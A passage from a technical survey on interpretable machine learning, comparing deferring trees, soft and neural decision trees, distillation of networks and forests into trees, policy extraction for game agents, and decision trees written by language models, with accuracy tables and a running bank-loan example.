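1. Train a temporary black box on all the data.
2. Grow a small deferring tree to go with it, using a version of the LicketySPLIT algorithm from the previous section.
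3. Give full weight to the cases that the tree defers and less weight to the others, depending on how far they are from the deferred region.
4. Train a new black box and a new tree with these weights, and repeat until no cases remain, the deferred group stops shrinking or the model reaches its maximum number of trees.

The reweighting is meant to prevent overfitting. A black box may look unusually accurate on some training cases because it has memorised them. No small tree can match it there, so the tree defers exactly those cases, and the black box then does badly on similar new ones. Keeping nearby cases in the training data gives later stages more evidence. A case outside the deferred region gets the weight

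(1 − μ)(1 + d)^(−γ),

where d is its distance from the region, and μ and γ are settings. The distance depends on how many other cases lie in between. If the tree defers applicants with debt payments between 35% and 45% of income, and a tenth of all applicants fall between 45% and 50%, then someone at 50% is at a distance of about 0.1. With μ = 0.2 and γ = 4, that applicant's weight is 0.55. At a distance of 0.5 it would be 0.16.

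The sequence of trees can also be written as a list of rules, with one rule for each leaf that makes a prediction. One model for recognising fraudulent websites has nine rules in three stages. No rule has more conditions than its tree has levels, whereas a single rule for a large forest may need conditions from every tree. But to explain a decision by the second tree, a reader also needs the path that led the first tree to defer.

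Heile and colleagues tested the method with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, as the black box. The table shows average test accuracy with the final deferral rate capped at 25%.

| Dataset | Single tree | Multistage defer tree | XGBoost | Cases deferred to XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer churn | 94.2% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 5% |
| Bicycle rentals | 93.5% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 15% |
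| Fraudulent websites | 95.3% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 19% |
| California housing | 88.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 21% |
| Wine quality | 83.4% | 87.9% | 88.6% | 20% |
| RL (competition data) | 76.1% | 79.7% | 82.8% | 14% |

On most of these datasets, the hybrid closed nearly all of the gap between the single tree and XGBoost, but on the RL data it closed only about half. Across all 25 datasets in the study, it came within 2 points of XGBoost while deferring at most about 40% of cases. None of the earlier hybrids could get that close without deferring most cases on some datasets. The set-up may have contributed to this difference, because HybridCORELS was limited to two conditions per rule and ten minutes per setting, while the multistage trees could have up to ten levels.

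Some of these models are small. A two-stage model for the bicycle data has 13 leaves. On the churn data, one setting gave an average of 17 leaves, with 95.8% accuracy and 13% of cases deferred.

### Are the deferred cases the ones that most need an explanation?

A tree defers the hard cases, and these may include those people are most likely to dispute. In the example with leaves A to D, the deferred cases make up 30% of the total but account for 26 of the 43 errors. Someone who gets a wrong decision is therefore more likely than others to have no explanation for it.

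In experiments with a single deferring tree, Heile and colleagues measured an error rate of 0.7% on the websites that the tree decided and 11.8% on those it deferred. For bicycle rentals, the figures were 1.6% and 14.9%. The difference was smaller on data about criminal reoffending, at 31.6% and 36.2%, because even the cases that the tree decided were hard to predict. Deferral does not necessarily cause these errors, since the tree might have made more of them on its own. But a tree that decides most cases can give a misleading impression of how many mistakes a person could trace.

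One reply is that readable rules determine which cases are deferred. The bank can tell an applicant exactly why her case went to the black box, and it can send all such cases to a loan officer for review. This is useful, but it does not explain the black box's decision, since two applicants can reach the same deferring leaf and get opposite answers. Wang and Lin suggest using a separate explanation method for the deferred cases, which brings back the problem that such explanations may not describe what the black box computed.

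Later trees can also shrink the region left to the black box, but every extra leaf makes the readable part harder to follow, and Heile and colleagues prove that removing some regions takes many leaves. Suppose an optimal tree defers 200 cases in one leaf, with a penalty of 0.1 per deferred case and 2 per test. A readable subtree that reproduces the black box's predictions for those cases must have at least 1 + (0.1 × 200)/2 = 11 leaves. If it had fewer, the optimal tree would have used it instead of deferring.

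Since the black box handles only the deferred region, it can also drop tests that always give the same result there. For the website data, dropping these tests and retraining reduced the average number of tests per deferred case from 4,071 to 1,985, still far too many for anyone to follow.

The strongest solution is to replace the final black box with a readable model. In most of the experiments, a sequence of trees ending in another single tree did much better than one near-optimal tree and left no case unexplained. On some datasets, an additive model with pair terms did almost as well as XGBoost when used as the final model, but it did clearly worse on the bicycle and website data. The objection no longer applies where these replacements are accurate enough, but elsewhere the bank still has to decide which cases can go without an explanation.

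The objective doesn't help with that decision because it applies the same penalty, λ, to deferring a refusal as to deferring an approval. The weights that Heile and colleagues use depend on distance from the deferred region, not on how much the decision affects the person. If refusals need reasons more than approvals do, a bank could set a higher penalty for deferring them, but none of the methods described here does this.

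### Which frontier moves

These methods choose better which cases to defer, so they reach higher accuracy while the tree decides the same share of cases. On the wine data, sending a random 20% of cases from the single tree to XGBoost would raise accuracy from 83.4% to about 84.4%. The multistage tree reached 87.9% while deferring the same share.

A deferring tree is an ordinary tree at full coverage and the black box at zero coverage, so deferral does not by itself move either end of the frontier. However, a more accurate black box can improve everything in between. Heile and colleagues also used TabPFN, the pretrained network from the previous section, as the final model on five datasets. The hybrids were within 0.7 points of TabPFN's accuracy while deferring at most 25% of cases.

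Coverage also leaves out the size of the readable part. The following models for the website data all have an accuracy of about 97%.

| Average number of leaves | Cases deferred to XGBoost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58% | 42% |
| 14 | 26% | 74% |
| 41 | 23% | 77% |
| 218 | 9% | 91% |

Going from 4 leaves to 14 adds 32 points of coverage, which is probably worthwhile for most users. Going from 41 to 218 adds only 14 and produces a model few people would read in full, although each decision may still be easy to follow. A new method could therefore raise coverage at the same accuracy just by using more leaves.

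Nearly all of this evidence comes from tabular data. In their one experiment with photographs of birds, Schwartz and colleagues first had to use a neural network to turn the images into named features. A later section covers this approach.

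## Does a tree stay readable when its tests are neural networks?

A deferring tree uses simple tests and passes the hard inputs to a black box. A neural tree instead puts a neural computation inside each test, so people can train the whole tree like a network. This has made trees more accurate, but even a short path is hard to read if the tests along it are hard to read.

### Soft trees

In an ordinary tree, an input goes either left or right at each node. In a soft tree, it goes right with probability

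p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the list of features, w is a list of weights and b is a bias. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching the leaf at its end. The tree's output is the average of the leaves' predictions, weighted by these probabilities.

Suppose the bank makes its three-test tree soft. For the applicant with debt payments of 45%, seven years in her job and no missed payments, the top node might compute

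20 × 0.45 (debt ratio) − 0.1 × 7 (years in job) + 0.5 × 0 (missed payments) − 7.3 = 1.

She then goes right with probability σ(1) = 0.73 and left with probability 0.27. If the lower-left node computes −2 and the lower-right node computes −1, she goes right at those nodes with probabilities 0.12 and 0.27, respectively. The leaves have the same default rates as in the first section.

| Leaf | Probability of reaching it | Default rate | Contribution |
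|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.27 × 0.88 = 0.24 | 4% | 1 point |
| Left, right | 0.27 × 0.12 = 0.03 | 60% | 2 points |
| Right, left | 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53 | 20% | 11 points |
| Right, right | 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.20 | 76% | 15 points |

The soft tree puts her risk of default at 29%, while the ordinary tree put it at 20%.

Gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, needs small changes in the weights to cause small changes in the output. In the ordinary tree, moving the debt threshold from 40% to 41% doesn't change this applicant's prediction, but moving it past 45% changes it abruptly. In the soft tree, raising the top node's bias by 0.1 raises her estimated risk by about half a point. If she repaid, training lowers that bias slightly and adjusts every other weight in the tree at the same time, which CART cannot do.

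The soft tree is harder to read for two reasons. Each test weighs all the features at once, as in an oblique tree. Every leaf also contributes to the output, so a single path no longer determines the prediction. In the table, the leaves other than the most likely one have almost half the weight.

The bank could harden the tree after training by always sending an applicant to the likelier side, but Panda, Genest and Easwaran (2026) note in *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* that this reduces accuracy. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) compared models for planning bridge maintenance and found that a soft tree and a neural network both clearly beat ordinary and oblique trees. Each had more than 400 parameters, and the paper rates both as offering little or no interpretability.

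### A soft tree that learned from a network

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, tried to get a readable model out of a good network. They used MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. A soft tree with eight levels recognised at most 94.45% of the test digits, while a convolutional network recognised 99.21%. They then trained a tree on targets that combined the correct labels with the network's predictions, a technique called distillation, which the next section covers for ordinary trees. This tree recognised 96.76% of the digits, which closed about half the gap, but it still made about four times as many mistakes as the network.

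To keep explanations short, they used only the prediction of the most likely leaf, which depends on the eight tests along one path. Those eight tests still contain 6,280 weights and biases in total. Averaging over all leaves was slightly more accurate, but a full explanation would then involve all 255 tests.

With images, a person can at least display a test's weights as a picture. One node in a smaller tree only had to separate 3s from 8s, and its picture highlighted the two places where extra strokes turn a 3 into an 8. In a tree for Connect Four, the top test separated games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre.

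The weights of a loan test do not form such a picture. Soft tests also do not guarantee a more accurate tree. On the printed-letter data from the first section, a soft tree with nine levels reached 78%, or 81% with help from neural networks that reached 95.9%. Breiman's single tree reached 87.6%, though the comparison is not quite fair because CART trees like his can grow deeper than nine levels.

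Soft trees can also get stuck in training. If a node sends nearly every input down the same branch with a probability of 0.999, small changes to its weights hardly affect the output. Frosst and Hinton therefore added a penalty for using the two branches unequally, which improved accuracy.

### From neural forests back to simple tests

In 2015, Peter Kontschieder and colleagues introduced deep neural decision forests, which applied soft trees to photographs. The method replaces the last layer of an image network with several trees and averages their results, as *Deep Neural Decision Forest for Acoustic Scene Classification* (2022) explains. Each test depends on an output of the network, and training adjusts the network and the trees together. *DecisioNet* (2022) credits the method with great performance on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. But a test such as "output 37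 is above 0" depends on a whole network, so a reader can no longer display it as a picture of pixel weights.

*Neural Oblivious Decision Ensembles for Deep Learning on Tabular Data* (Popov, Morozov and Babenko, 2019) applied the idea to tabular data with a model called NODE. All nodes on the same level of a NODE tree share one test, so a tree with six levels amounts to a lookup table with 64 entries. NODE chooses features with a function called entmax, which can give most of them a weight of exactly zero. A test may therefore depend on just a few features, though NODE doesn't limit it to one.

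After tuning, NODE had the lowest error on four of six large datasets. On particle-physics data, its error was 21.0%, compared with 23.3% for XGBoost's boosted trees and 21.4% for an ordinary network. NODE uses up to 2,048 trees, and in its layered versions the later trees take the outputs of earlier ones as features. A reader would have to work out what those outputs mean to understand the later tests.

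*GRANDE* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2023) went back to tests that compare one feature with one threshold. When the tree makes a prediction, a test such as "debt over 40%" is either true or false. During training, the method uses a straight-through operator, which treats that sudden step as a smooth curve to calculate how to adjust the threshold.

GRANDE had the best F1 score on ten of 19 datasets, ahead of XGBoost, NODE and CatBoost, another program for boosted trees. It did especially well on small datasets. But by balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, GRANDE and CatBoost each came first on nine datasets (Marton, 2026, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*).

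GRANDE also makes individual predictions somewhat easier to read. A model can contain 1,024 trees, but it weights them differently for each input, depending on which leaves the input reaches. For one fraudulent website, whose domain name had an added prefix or suffix, a single tree with two levels had 94% of the weight. If each tree outputs a probability, the other 1,023 together could shift that tree's result by at most 6 percentage points.

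Marton reports that, across the datasets, the tree with the most weight had only about three tests on average. That tree is a good explanation when it has most of the weight, as it did for the website, but a much poorer one when the weight is spread over hundreds of trees.

Panda and colleagues argue that the straight-through operator hampers training because it adjusts a different function from the one the tree computes. Their method, DTSemNet, trains a ReLU network that makes exactly the same decisions as a hard oblique tree. The network can score each leaf by adding up the sizes of the test results, leaving out any test that points away from that leaf. With the results 1, −2 and −1 from the loan example, the leaf the hard tree would choose scores 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The others score 3, 3 and 1, so picking the highest score gives the same leaf.

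On every classification dataset in the comparison, DTSemNet was more accurate than CART and three newer methods for training single trees. On a regression dataset about CT scans, its typical error was 1.09, compared with 5.78 for CART, even though DTSemNet used only five levels and CART had no depth limit.

But each of its tests weighs 384 features, and each leaf contains a formula over the same features. One prediction therefore involves five tests and a formula, or 2,310 numbers. A path through a CART tree may be much longer, but each step uses only one feature and one threshold.

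### Neural-backed decision trees

In *NBDT*, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) claim to improve both accuracy and interpretability. They turn only the last layer of a trained image network into a tree. The earlier layers convert a photograph into a list of features. The last layer has a list of weights for each class, and it scores the class by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results, which is called the inner product. The method has five steps.

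1. Scale the classes' weight lists to the same length and cluster them by similarity, so that similar classes such as cat and dog join first and all classes end up under one root.
2. Give each inner node the average of the weight lists of the classes below it.
3. At each node, take the inner product of the photograph's features with each child's list, and convert the results into probabilities.
4. Multiply the probabilities along each path and predict the class with the highest product.
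5. Train the network with an extra tree loss, which penalises it when the path to the correct class has a low probability. The weight on this loss grows during training.

Suppose the network's scores for a photograph are 2.0 for cat, 1.6 for dog, 2.2 for car and −1.0 for truck. The ordinary last layer would classify it as a car. In the tree, the node above cat and dog has the average of their scores, 1.8, and the node above car and truck has 0.6. The photograph goes to the first node with probability σ(1.8 − 0.6) = 0.77, and from there to cat with probability σ(2.0 − 1.6) = 0.60. The probability of cat is therefore 0.77 × 0.60 = 0.46. The probability of car is 0.23 × 0.96 = 0.22, so the tree classifies the photograph as a cat.

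The table gives the accuracy of these trees on four sets of photographs. The last column shows the accuracy of networks that Wan and colleagues trained with the tree loss but ran with an ordinary last layer.

| Dataset | Classes | Original network | Neural-backed tree | Tree loss, ordinary last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 97.62% | 97.55% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 82.09% | 82.97% | 82.87% |
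| TinyImageNet | 200 | 67.65% | 67.72% | 68.51% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 77.23% | 76.60% | – |

The trees nearly match or slightly beat the original networks. With a smaller network, ResNet18, the neural-backed tree reached 77.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while a deep neural decision forest reached 67.2%.

But most of the improvement on CIFAR-100 came from the extra loss, since the network kept nearly all of it without the tree. On TinyImageNet, removing the tree raised accuracy by 0.8 points, and by 2.3 points with ResNet18. So on some data the tree is still slightly less accurate than a network trained the same way.

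The best results also depend on comparing all paths, which lets a confident decision lower down make up for a doubtful one near the root. Always following the likelier branch instead reduced accuracy on TinyImageNet from 67.7% to 64.4%. But when the tree compares all paths, the path that a reader sees does not fully explain the prediction, which also depends on the probabilities of the other paths.

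### Did the trees help people find mistakes?

Wan and colleagues tested whether people can tell when the model is wrong, a question they adapted from the apartment-price experiments. Each participant saw explanations for three images and had to pick the one the model had misclassified. Participants answered correctly 237 times out of 600 when the explanation was the tree's sequence of decisions, compared with 87 out of 600 when it was a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced a prediction.

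Wan and colleagues describe this as nearly three times better. But picking one of three images at random would give about 200 correct answers, so people did only modestly better than chance with the tree and much worse than chance with the maps. One reason is that the display left out the tree's final decision, where about 37% of its errors occurred.

In another test, participants classified images so blurred that only 27% of answers were correct without help. They then saw two conflicting predictions, one from the tree with its path and one from the network with a saliency map. Each model was right on 30% of the images, but 52% of answers followed the tree and 28% followed the network.

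When the two models made the same prediction and participants chose which explanation to trust, 65.9% preferred the tree's, rising to 73.5% when the prediction was wrong. The researchers count this as improved trust, but it could equally mean that people find a path through the tree persuasive whether or not it is right.

### What stays hidden

The tree in a neural-backed model uses only the class scores, because averaging several inner products gives the same result as taking one inner product with the averaged weights. The network that produces those scores is as hard to read as before. With ten classes, only 5,120 of ResNet18's roughly 11 million weights are in the last layer.

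Li, Song and colleagues (2022) note in a survey that hybrids often gain performance by giving a tree features from inside a network. Trees work best with meaningful features, but these features have no names.

The nodes have no names at first either. The clustering groups classes by their weights, and Wan and colleagues then label each group with the closest shared category in WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns. They treat the label as a hypothesis and test it on classes the network has never seen, such as an elephant, which should go to the "animal" side. For one network, the root sent 80–95% of unseen animals and vehicles to the expected side.

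Other images showed that the label "vehicle" was incomplete. The model classified 88% of seashore photographs as vehicles with a blue background, mostly ships, although the photographs contained no vehicles. A reader who sees only the label would not know that water also matters. In a less accurate network, the clustering put frog, cat and airplane in a group that has no obvious name.

### Tests that compare inputs with examples

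Some trees show examples of what their tests look for instead of naming the tests. ProtoTree, which Meike Nauta, Ron van Bree and Christin Seifert presented in 2021, classifies birds and cars by looking for particular image patches. Each node stores a prototype, a list of numbers that represents a small patch. A network turns the photograph into a grid of such lists, and the model finds the one closest to the prototype. If the distance between them is d, the photograph goes right with probability e^(−d), which is 0.90 for a distance of 0.1 and 0.14 for a distance of 2. For display, the method replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a training photograph, so a reader might see a red patch on a wing.

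But the network measures the distance, and patches it scores as similar may not look similar to a person. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed this in 2021 for ProtoPNet, an earlier model that matches patches in a similar way but has no tree. They changed a photograph in ways people could not see, which made the network match a prototype with an unrelated part of the bird. In 2022 Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested several explanation methods, including ProtoTree, on people. Participants' judgments of which patches were similar often differed from the models' scores, and participants also tended to believe explanations of wrong predictions.

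With tabular data, a tree can compare examples without a network. *Interpretable and Accurate Hybrid Decision Trees with Selective Case-Based Splits* (Landi, Cascione and Guidotti, 2026) describes a tree in which each node can use an ordinary test, a weighted sum of two features or a comparison with stored cases. For example, a node might test whether an applicant is closer to borrower A, who repaid, than to borrower B, who defaulted. The comparison can use just a few features, such as debt and years in the job.

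This is easier to picture than a weighted sum, but mathematically it is one. With ordinary straight-line distance, the condition "x is closer to A than to B" is the same as

2(B − A)·x < B·B − A·A,

which is an oblique split. The gain in readability comes from showing two real cases in place of the weights, and from using few features.

The result also depends on the scale, which the sentence doesn't mention. Suppose A had debt payments of 30% and nine years in the job, B had 50% and two years, and the applicant has 45% and seven years. If 10 points of debt count as much as five years in the job, her distance is 1.55 from A and 1.12 from B, so she resembles B, who defaulted. If 10 points count as much as two years, the distances are 1.80 and 2.55, so she resembles A, who repaid. Landi and colleagues try different scalings at each comparison and keep the one that best separates the training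 cases, so a reader needs to see the scale as well as the two borrowers.

On 25 datasets, Landi and colleagues' mixed trees ranked above trees with only one kind of test and showed no statistically significant difference from forests or boosted trees. The mixed trees also had fewer nodes than ordinary trees, though a node with a stored case contains more information than one with a single threshold. Training took 390 seconds on average, compared with 0.15 seconds for an ordinary tree. The researchers have not yet tested the trees on people.

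### Where the complexity goes

If a test can be anything, the number of leaves no longer measures readability. We can write any yes/no classifier, including a huge network, as a tree with two leaves whose only test is the classifier itself. For example, a tree for the parity of 20 bits needs over a million leaves if each test reads one bit, 21 if the tests can count the ones, and only two if the test is "is the number of ones odd?" All three trees compute the same function, but the smaller ones do more of the computation inside their tests.

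*Gradient Boosted Decision Tree Neural Network* (Saberian, Delgado and Raimond, 2019) shows how to rewrite any tree ensemble as a network with one hidden unit per leaf. The bank's forest of 100 four-leaf trees would become a network with 400 hidden units, and neither form would be easier to read than the other.

Moving complexity into the tests can still help if people can check a test's result without following the calculation. Anyone can see whether a photograph shows an animal, so a person can catch a wrong turn at a node that separates animals from vehicles. This works only if the node actually responds to animals, and the seashore photographs are a reason to doubt this. Labelling the node after training doesn't ensure it, so in some hybrids, covered in a later section, the concepts are chosen first and the network is trained to recognise them.

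## Can a network be copied into a tree or a readable program?

Distillation leaves the network unchanged and trains a separate model to give the same answers, whereas neural trees put a network inside the tree. The separate model can be an ordinary tree, trained on newly generated inputs that the network has labeled. Generating inputs avoids the shortage of examples near the leaves of a large tree. The bank has only 1,000 past loans, but a network trained on them can label as many invented applicants as the tree needs.

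### TREPAN

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, introduced TREPAN, the classic version of this idea, in the mid-1990s. Before choosing the test at a node, TREPAN collects at least 1,000 examples that reach it. Suppose a node receives only applicants with debt payments over 40% of income. If the training data contain fewer than 1,000 of them, TREPAN generates more. It draws each feature's value at random, with the same frequencies as in the training data, but keeps debt payments above 40% of income. It then uses the network to label each new applicant.

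A method that draws each feature separately may generate a 20-year-old who has held her job for 25 years. Parts of the tree may therefore describe the network's outputs for people who cannot exist.

TREPAN next expands the node with the highest value of

share of inputs that reach it × share of those on which tree and network disagree.

If 30% of inputs reach a node and the disagreement there is 10%, the node scores 0.03. It comes before a node that 5% of inputs reach with 40% disagreement, which scores 0.02. Tests can have the form "at least m of these n conditions hold", so the rule about ten of 20 warning signs takes a single test instead of an enormous tree of ordinary tests.

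Craven and Shavlik limited their trees to 15 tests and compared them with C4.5, a tree algorithm similar to CART that learns from the data alone.

| Dataset | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | Agreement of TREPAN's tree with network | Tests (C4.5) | Tests (TREPAN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Gene promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
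| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's copies closed 29% to 80% of the gap between C4.5 and the network, although the improvement on the promoter data was not statistically significant. The copies had fewer tests than C4.5's trees, but each test could contain several conditions, and on three of the four datasets the copies had more conditions in total.

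### What 95% agreement can hide

A copy's fidelity, or how often it agrees with the original, can be low even when the two are about equally accurate. On the promoter data, the tree and the network differ by 3 points in accuracy but give different answers in one case out of seven.

High fidelity can mislead too. Suppose 60 of the bank's 1,000 applicants are self-employed. The network refuses 50 of them for that reason, while the tree, which has no test for self-employment, approves all 60. If the two agree on everyone else, fidelity is 95% overall but only 17% among the self-employed. An inspector who reads the tree will wrongly conclude that self-employment plays no part in the bank's decisions.

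For this reason, *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017) calls for fidelity in all parts of the feature space, which can require a larger, less readable tree. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) instead uses learning theory to calculate how many labelled examples and tests a copy needs for a statistical guarantee, with gender bias in BERT-based language models as its case study. But the bank's misleading tree would meet a guarantee that the copy disagrees with the original on at most 5% of inputs.

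How much this matters depends on what the copy is for. If the bank keeps using the network and shows people the tree as an explanation, the explanation is false whenever the two disagree. If the bank discards the network and lets the tree decide, the path through the tree truly explains each decision, and only accuracy matters. The copies in the table would then lose between 1.4 and 3 points of accuracy.

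### Exact copies of forests

A single tree can copy a forest exactly. One way is to attach the second tree to every leaf of the first, the third to every leaf of the result, and so on, then label each final leaf with the majority vote. Ten trees with three levels each become one tree with at most 30 levels. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, look for the smallest tree that always gives the same answer as the forest.

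Their algorithm uses the boxes described in the first section, into which the forest's thresholds divide the space of inputs. A region made up of such boxes needs no test if the forest gives the same answer throughout. Otherwise,

depth(region) = minimum over thresholds of 1 + max(depth(one side), depth(other side)).

Like GOSDT, the program reuses results for regions it has already solved. The problem is NP-hard, and the running time grows exponentially with the number of features.

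Vidal and colleagues converted forests into equivalent single trees on six datasets. Each forest had ten trees, with about 51 leaves in total. The equivalent tree with the fewest leaves had 227 on average, or 567 if the algorithm minimised depth instead. A tree with 12 leaves replaced a forest with 43 on pulsar data, but replacing a forest with 61 leaves on breast-cancer data took a tree with 890. *On Computing Optimal Tree Ensembles* (2023) proves that the difference in size can be exponential.

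Many of these leaves cover cases that never occur, such as pregnant men. When the researchers removed every test that had no training examples on one side, the trees averaged 33 leaves, and accuracy fell only from 80.4% to 80.3%. A pruned tree is no longer an exact copy, because a new input may belong on a side that was removed, but it may still be a good model. The researchers had picked datasets on which a forest clearly beat CART, so these small trees are probably better than the ones CART finds.

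### When a small copy exists

*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) examines when a shallow tree can imitate a black box. One example is a black box that accepts every point inside a disc of radius 1.

- If every test is a vertical line, no tree works, because it cannot separate a point inside the disc from one directly above it on the outside.
- If the lines can run in any direction, a tree can come as close as anyone likes. But the more the data crowd around the edge of the disc, the more lines it needs, and no fixed number is enough for all possible data.
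- If no data fall in a ring just outside the disc, a polygon fits into the gap and separates the two classes perfectly. A ring of width 0.1 has room for an octagon, so eight tests are enough wherever the other points lie. A ring of width 0.01 takes 23.

Bressan and colleagues prove that these three cases are the only ones for any yes/no black box and any sufficiently simple family of tests. If each level of accuracy has a depth that is enough for any data, then one fixed depth is enough for every level of accuracy. The main step of the proof stacks trees as above. If, for any data, some tree of depth d beats guessing by a fixed margin, then a vote among a fixed number r of such trees can classify a whole sample correctly, and stacking them gives one tree of depth r × d.

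However, a fixed depth can still be large. Any rule about 20 yes/no features belongs to the third case, because a tree with 20 levels can test them all. This includes parity, which needs a tree with more than a million leaves. The theorem also proves only that a tree exists, without giving an efficient way to find it.

### Copying an agent that plays games

Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error to choose actions, for example in a video game. The network's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Copying a policy is harder than copying a classifier, because one wrong move can lead the copy to positions that the network never reaches and that are therefore missing from the training data. An older method, DAGGER, lets the copy play, labels the positions it reaches with the network's choices, adds them to the training data and repeats.

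VIPER, from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, also considers how much is at stake in each position s. It samples positions in proportion to

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the reward the network can expect from that position and Q(s, a) is the reward if it first takes action a. In the table-tennis game Pong, the worst move might cost 0.05 points while the ball is far away and a full point when it is about to pass the paddle. VIPER would then sample the second position 20 times as often. CART grows the tree on these samples.

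The tree for Pong had 384 tests and achieved a perfect score, as the network did. DAGGER needed a tree about ten times as large. A single test was enough to balance a pole on a moving cart. The tree for a simulated running robot had 4,878 tests and reached 96% of the network's reward.

The researchers also used a simplified Pong to show that a readable copy can be checked and repaired. VIPER produced a tree with 15 tests that played perfectly in trials. A program that checks logical formulas then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree could lose. The researchers located the faulty decision, added one test at the top of the tree, and proved in under five seconds that the repaired version never loses. The copying had introduced this flaw, which the original network didn't have, but the researchers had no way of knowing whether the network had other flaws.

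*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that large VIPER trees are too deep for people to work through by hand. The trees can also play much worse than the networks they copy. In *DiPRL* (2026), VIPER's trees scored 0.55 in a puzzle about finding a key and opening a door, while the network scored 0.97. In a moon-landing game, the trees scored 164 and the network scored 283.

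*DiPRL* trains a readable program directly instead of copying a network. It starts with a soft mixture of possible program structures and gradually pushes it towards a single one, so performance doesn't drop suddenly when the final program replaces the mixture. Other recent work still copies networks. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) shortens the copied trees afterwards, and *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) turns agents into rules in the logic language Prolog.

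### Trees written by language models

A language model can write a tree from what it has learned from text about the subject, without copying any network's predictions. This is most useful when data are scarce. In *From Prompts to Trees*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) divide the work into three steps.

1. The language model receives the names and types of the features, but no data. It writes at least ten rules, such as "age is at least 20", and rates its confidence in each from 1 to 10.
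2. An ordinary program arranges the rules into a tree with three or four levels. At each node it starts with the most confident rules and picks the one that best separates the few labelled examples.
3. The language model reviews each path and replaces the label at the leaf if it gives another label a probability above 70%.

On eight datasets with two examples per class, these trees averaged 75.3% accuracy, compared with 67.6% for logistic regression, 63.7% for CART and 58.7% for XGBoost. The lead shrinks with more data, as it did in predicting diabetes.

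| Labelled examples | Language model's tree | CART | XGBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76.4% | 54.6% | 69.0% | 61.8% |
| 8 | 77.0% | 62.4% | 62.6% | 67.4% |
| 16 | 77.0% | 66.3% | 70.8% | 73.0% |
| 32 | 77.0% | 68.6% | 70.8% | 74.8% |

The tree hardly improves after the first four examples, so nearly all of its accuracy comes from the language model's knowledge. On another dataset, logistic regression overtakes it at 48 examples. *FORESTLLM* (2026) uses a language model in a similar way to build a forest, so a prediction no longer follows a single readable path.

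With more data, a language model can work more like an analyst. In *Talking Trees*, Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 tools to inspect the data, grow and prune branches, and test the result on held-out cases. The model had up to 20 rounds, and each tree took at most ten minutes to build and cost no more than $0.30.

On 17 datasets with up to 2,500 rows, GPT-5's trees beat tuned CART trees on all but one, where the difference was 0.1%. They beat XGBoost on only two. The tree's typical error was 3% lower than XGBoost's for medical insurance costs, but 75% higher for concrete strength and about twice as high for aircraft wing noise. When the researchers let GPT-5 use any kind of model for the wing data, its error fell from 2.96 to 1.62. GPT-5 built both models from the same data, so most of the gap on this dataset comes from the restriction to a single tree.

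GPT-5 might have seen these public datasets in training. To check, the researchers shuffled the values in each column and the training labels, but left the descriptions intact. A model that had memorised the answers would still have done well. On a dataset about attendance at fitness classes, the score fell from 0.82 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. When GPT-5 wrote the tree in a single response, without testing it on data, the tree scored 0.69.

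People can also give such a system knowledge that is missing from the data. In one experiment, researchers removed blood glucose from the diabetes data and told GPT-5 only that the measurement would be available later. The resulting tree did about as well as one trained with the glucose data.

### A readable tree from an unreadable author

Nobody can follow how GPT-5 arrived at a tree, but this matters less than it does for a copied network, because the language model plays no part in the decisions once the tree is finished. Any prejudice that affects an applicant must therefore appear in a test or a leaf. Yakushev and colleagues asked for trees in which risk only rises or only falls with certain features, and nearly all the trees they got met this requirement. A prompt cannot guarantee that a tree will meet it, but anyone can check whether the finished tree does.

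The reasons behind the tests are harder to check. An analyst who doubts a threshold in a CART tree can recalculate it from the records, but a language model's threshold might come from a medical guideline or from a stereotype in its training text. Four labelled examples are too few to expose a bad rule. Qiu and colleagues warn that their trees inherit the language model's biases. GPT-5's log of edits and reasoning helps with debugging, but Yakushev and colleagues do not treat it as a guarantee.

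These methods also depend on features with meaningful names. When Qiu and colleagues hid the feature names and the task description, the language models' own predictions became much less accurate. A name such as "pixel 312" would be no more helpful than a hidden one. VIPER has a similar limit. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that VIPER scales poorly to inputs with many dimensions. VIPER's tree for Pong based its decisions on quantities such as the ball's position and speed, which a separate step first extracted from the screen.

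## Can a network supply the concepts and a tree make the decision?

VIPER's tree for Pong relied on a separate step to turn the screen into meaningful quantities. The same approach can work for photographs and text. A neural network turns the raw input into named concepts, such as "the wing is red", and a tree or another readable model makes the decision from them.

### A layer of named concepts

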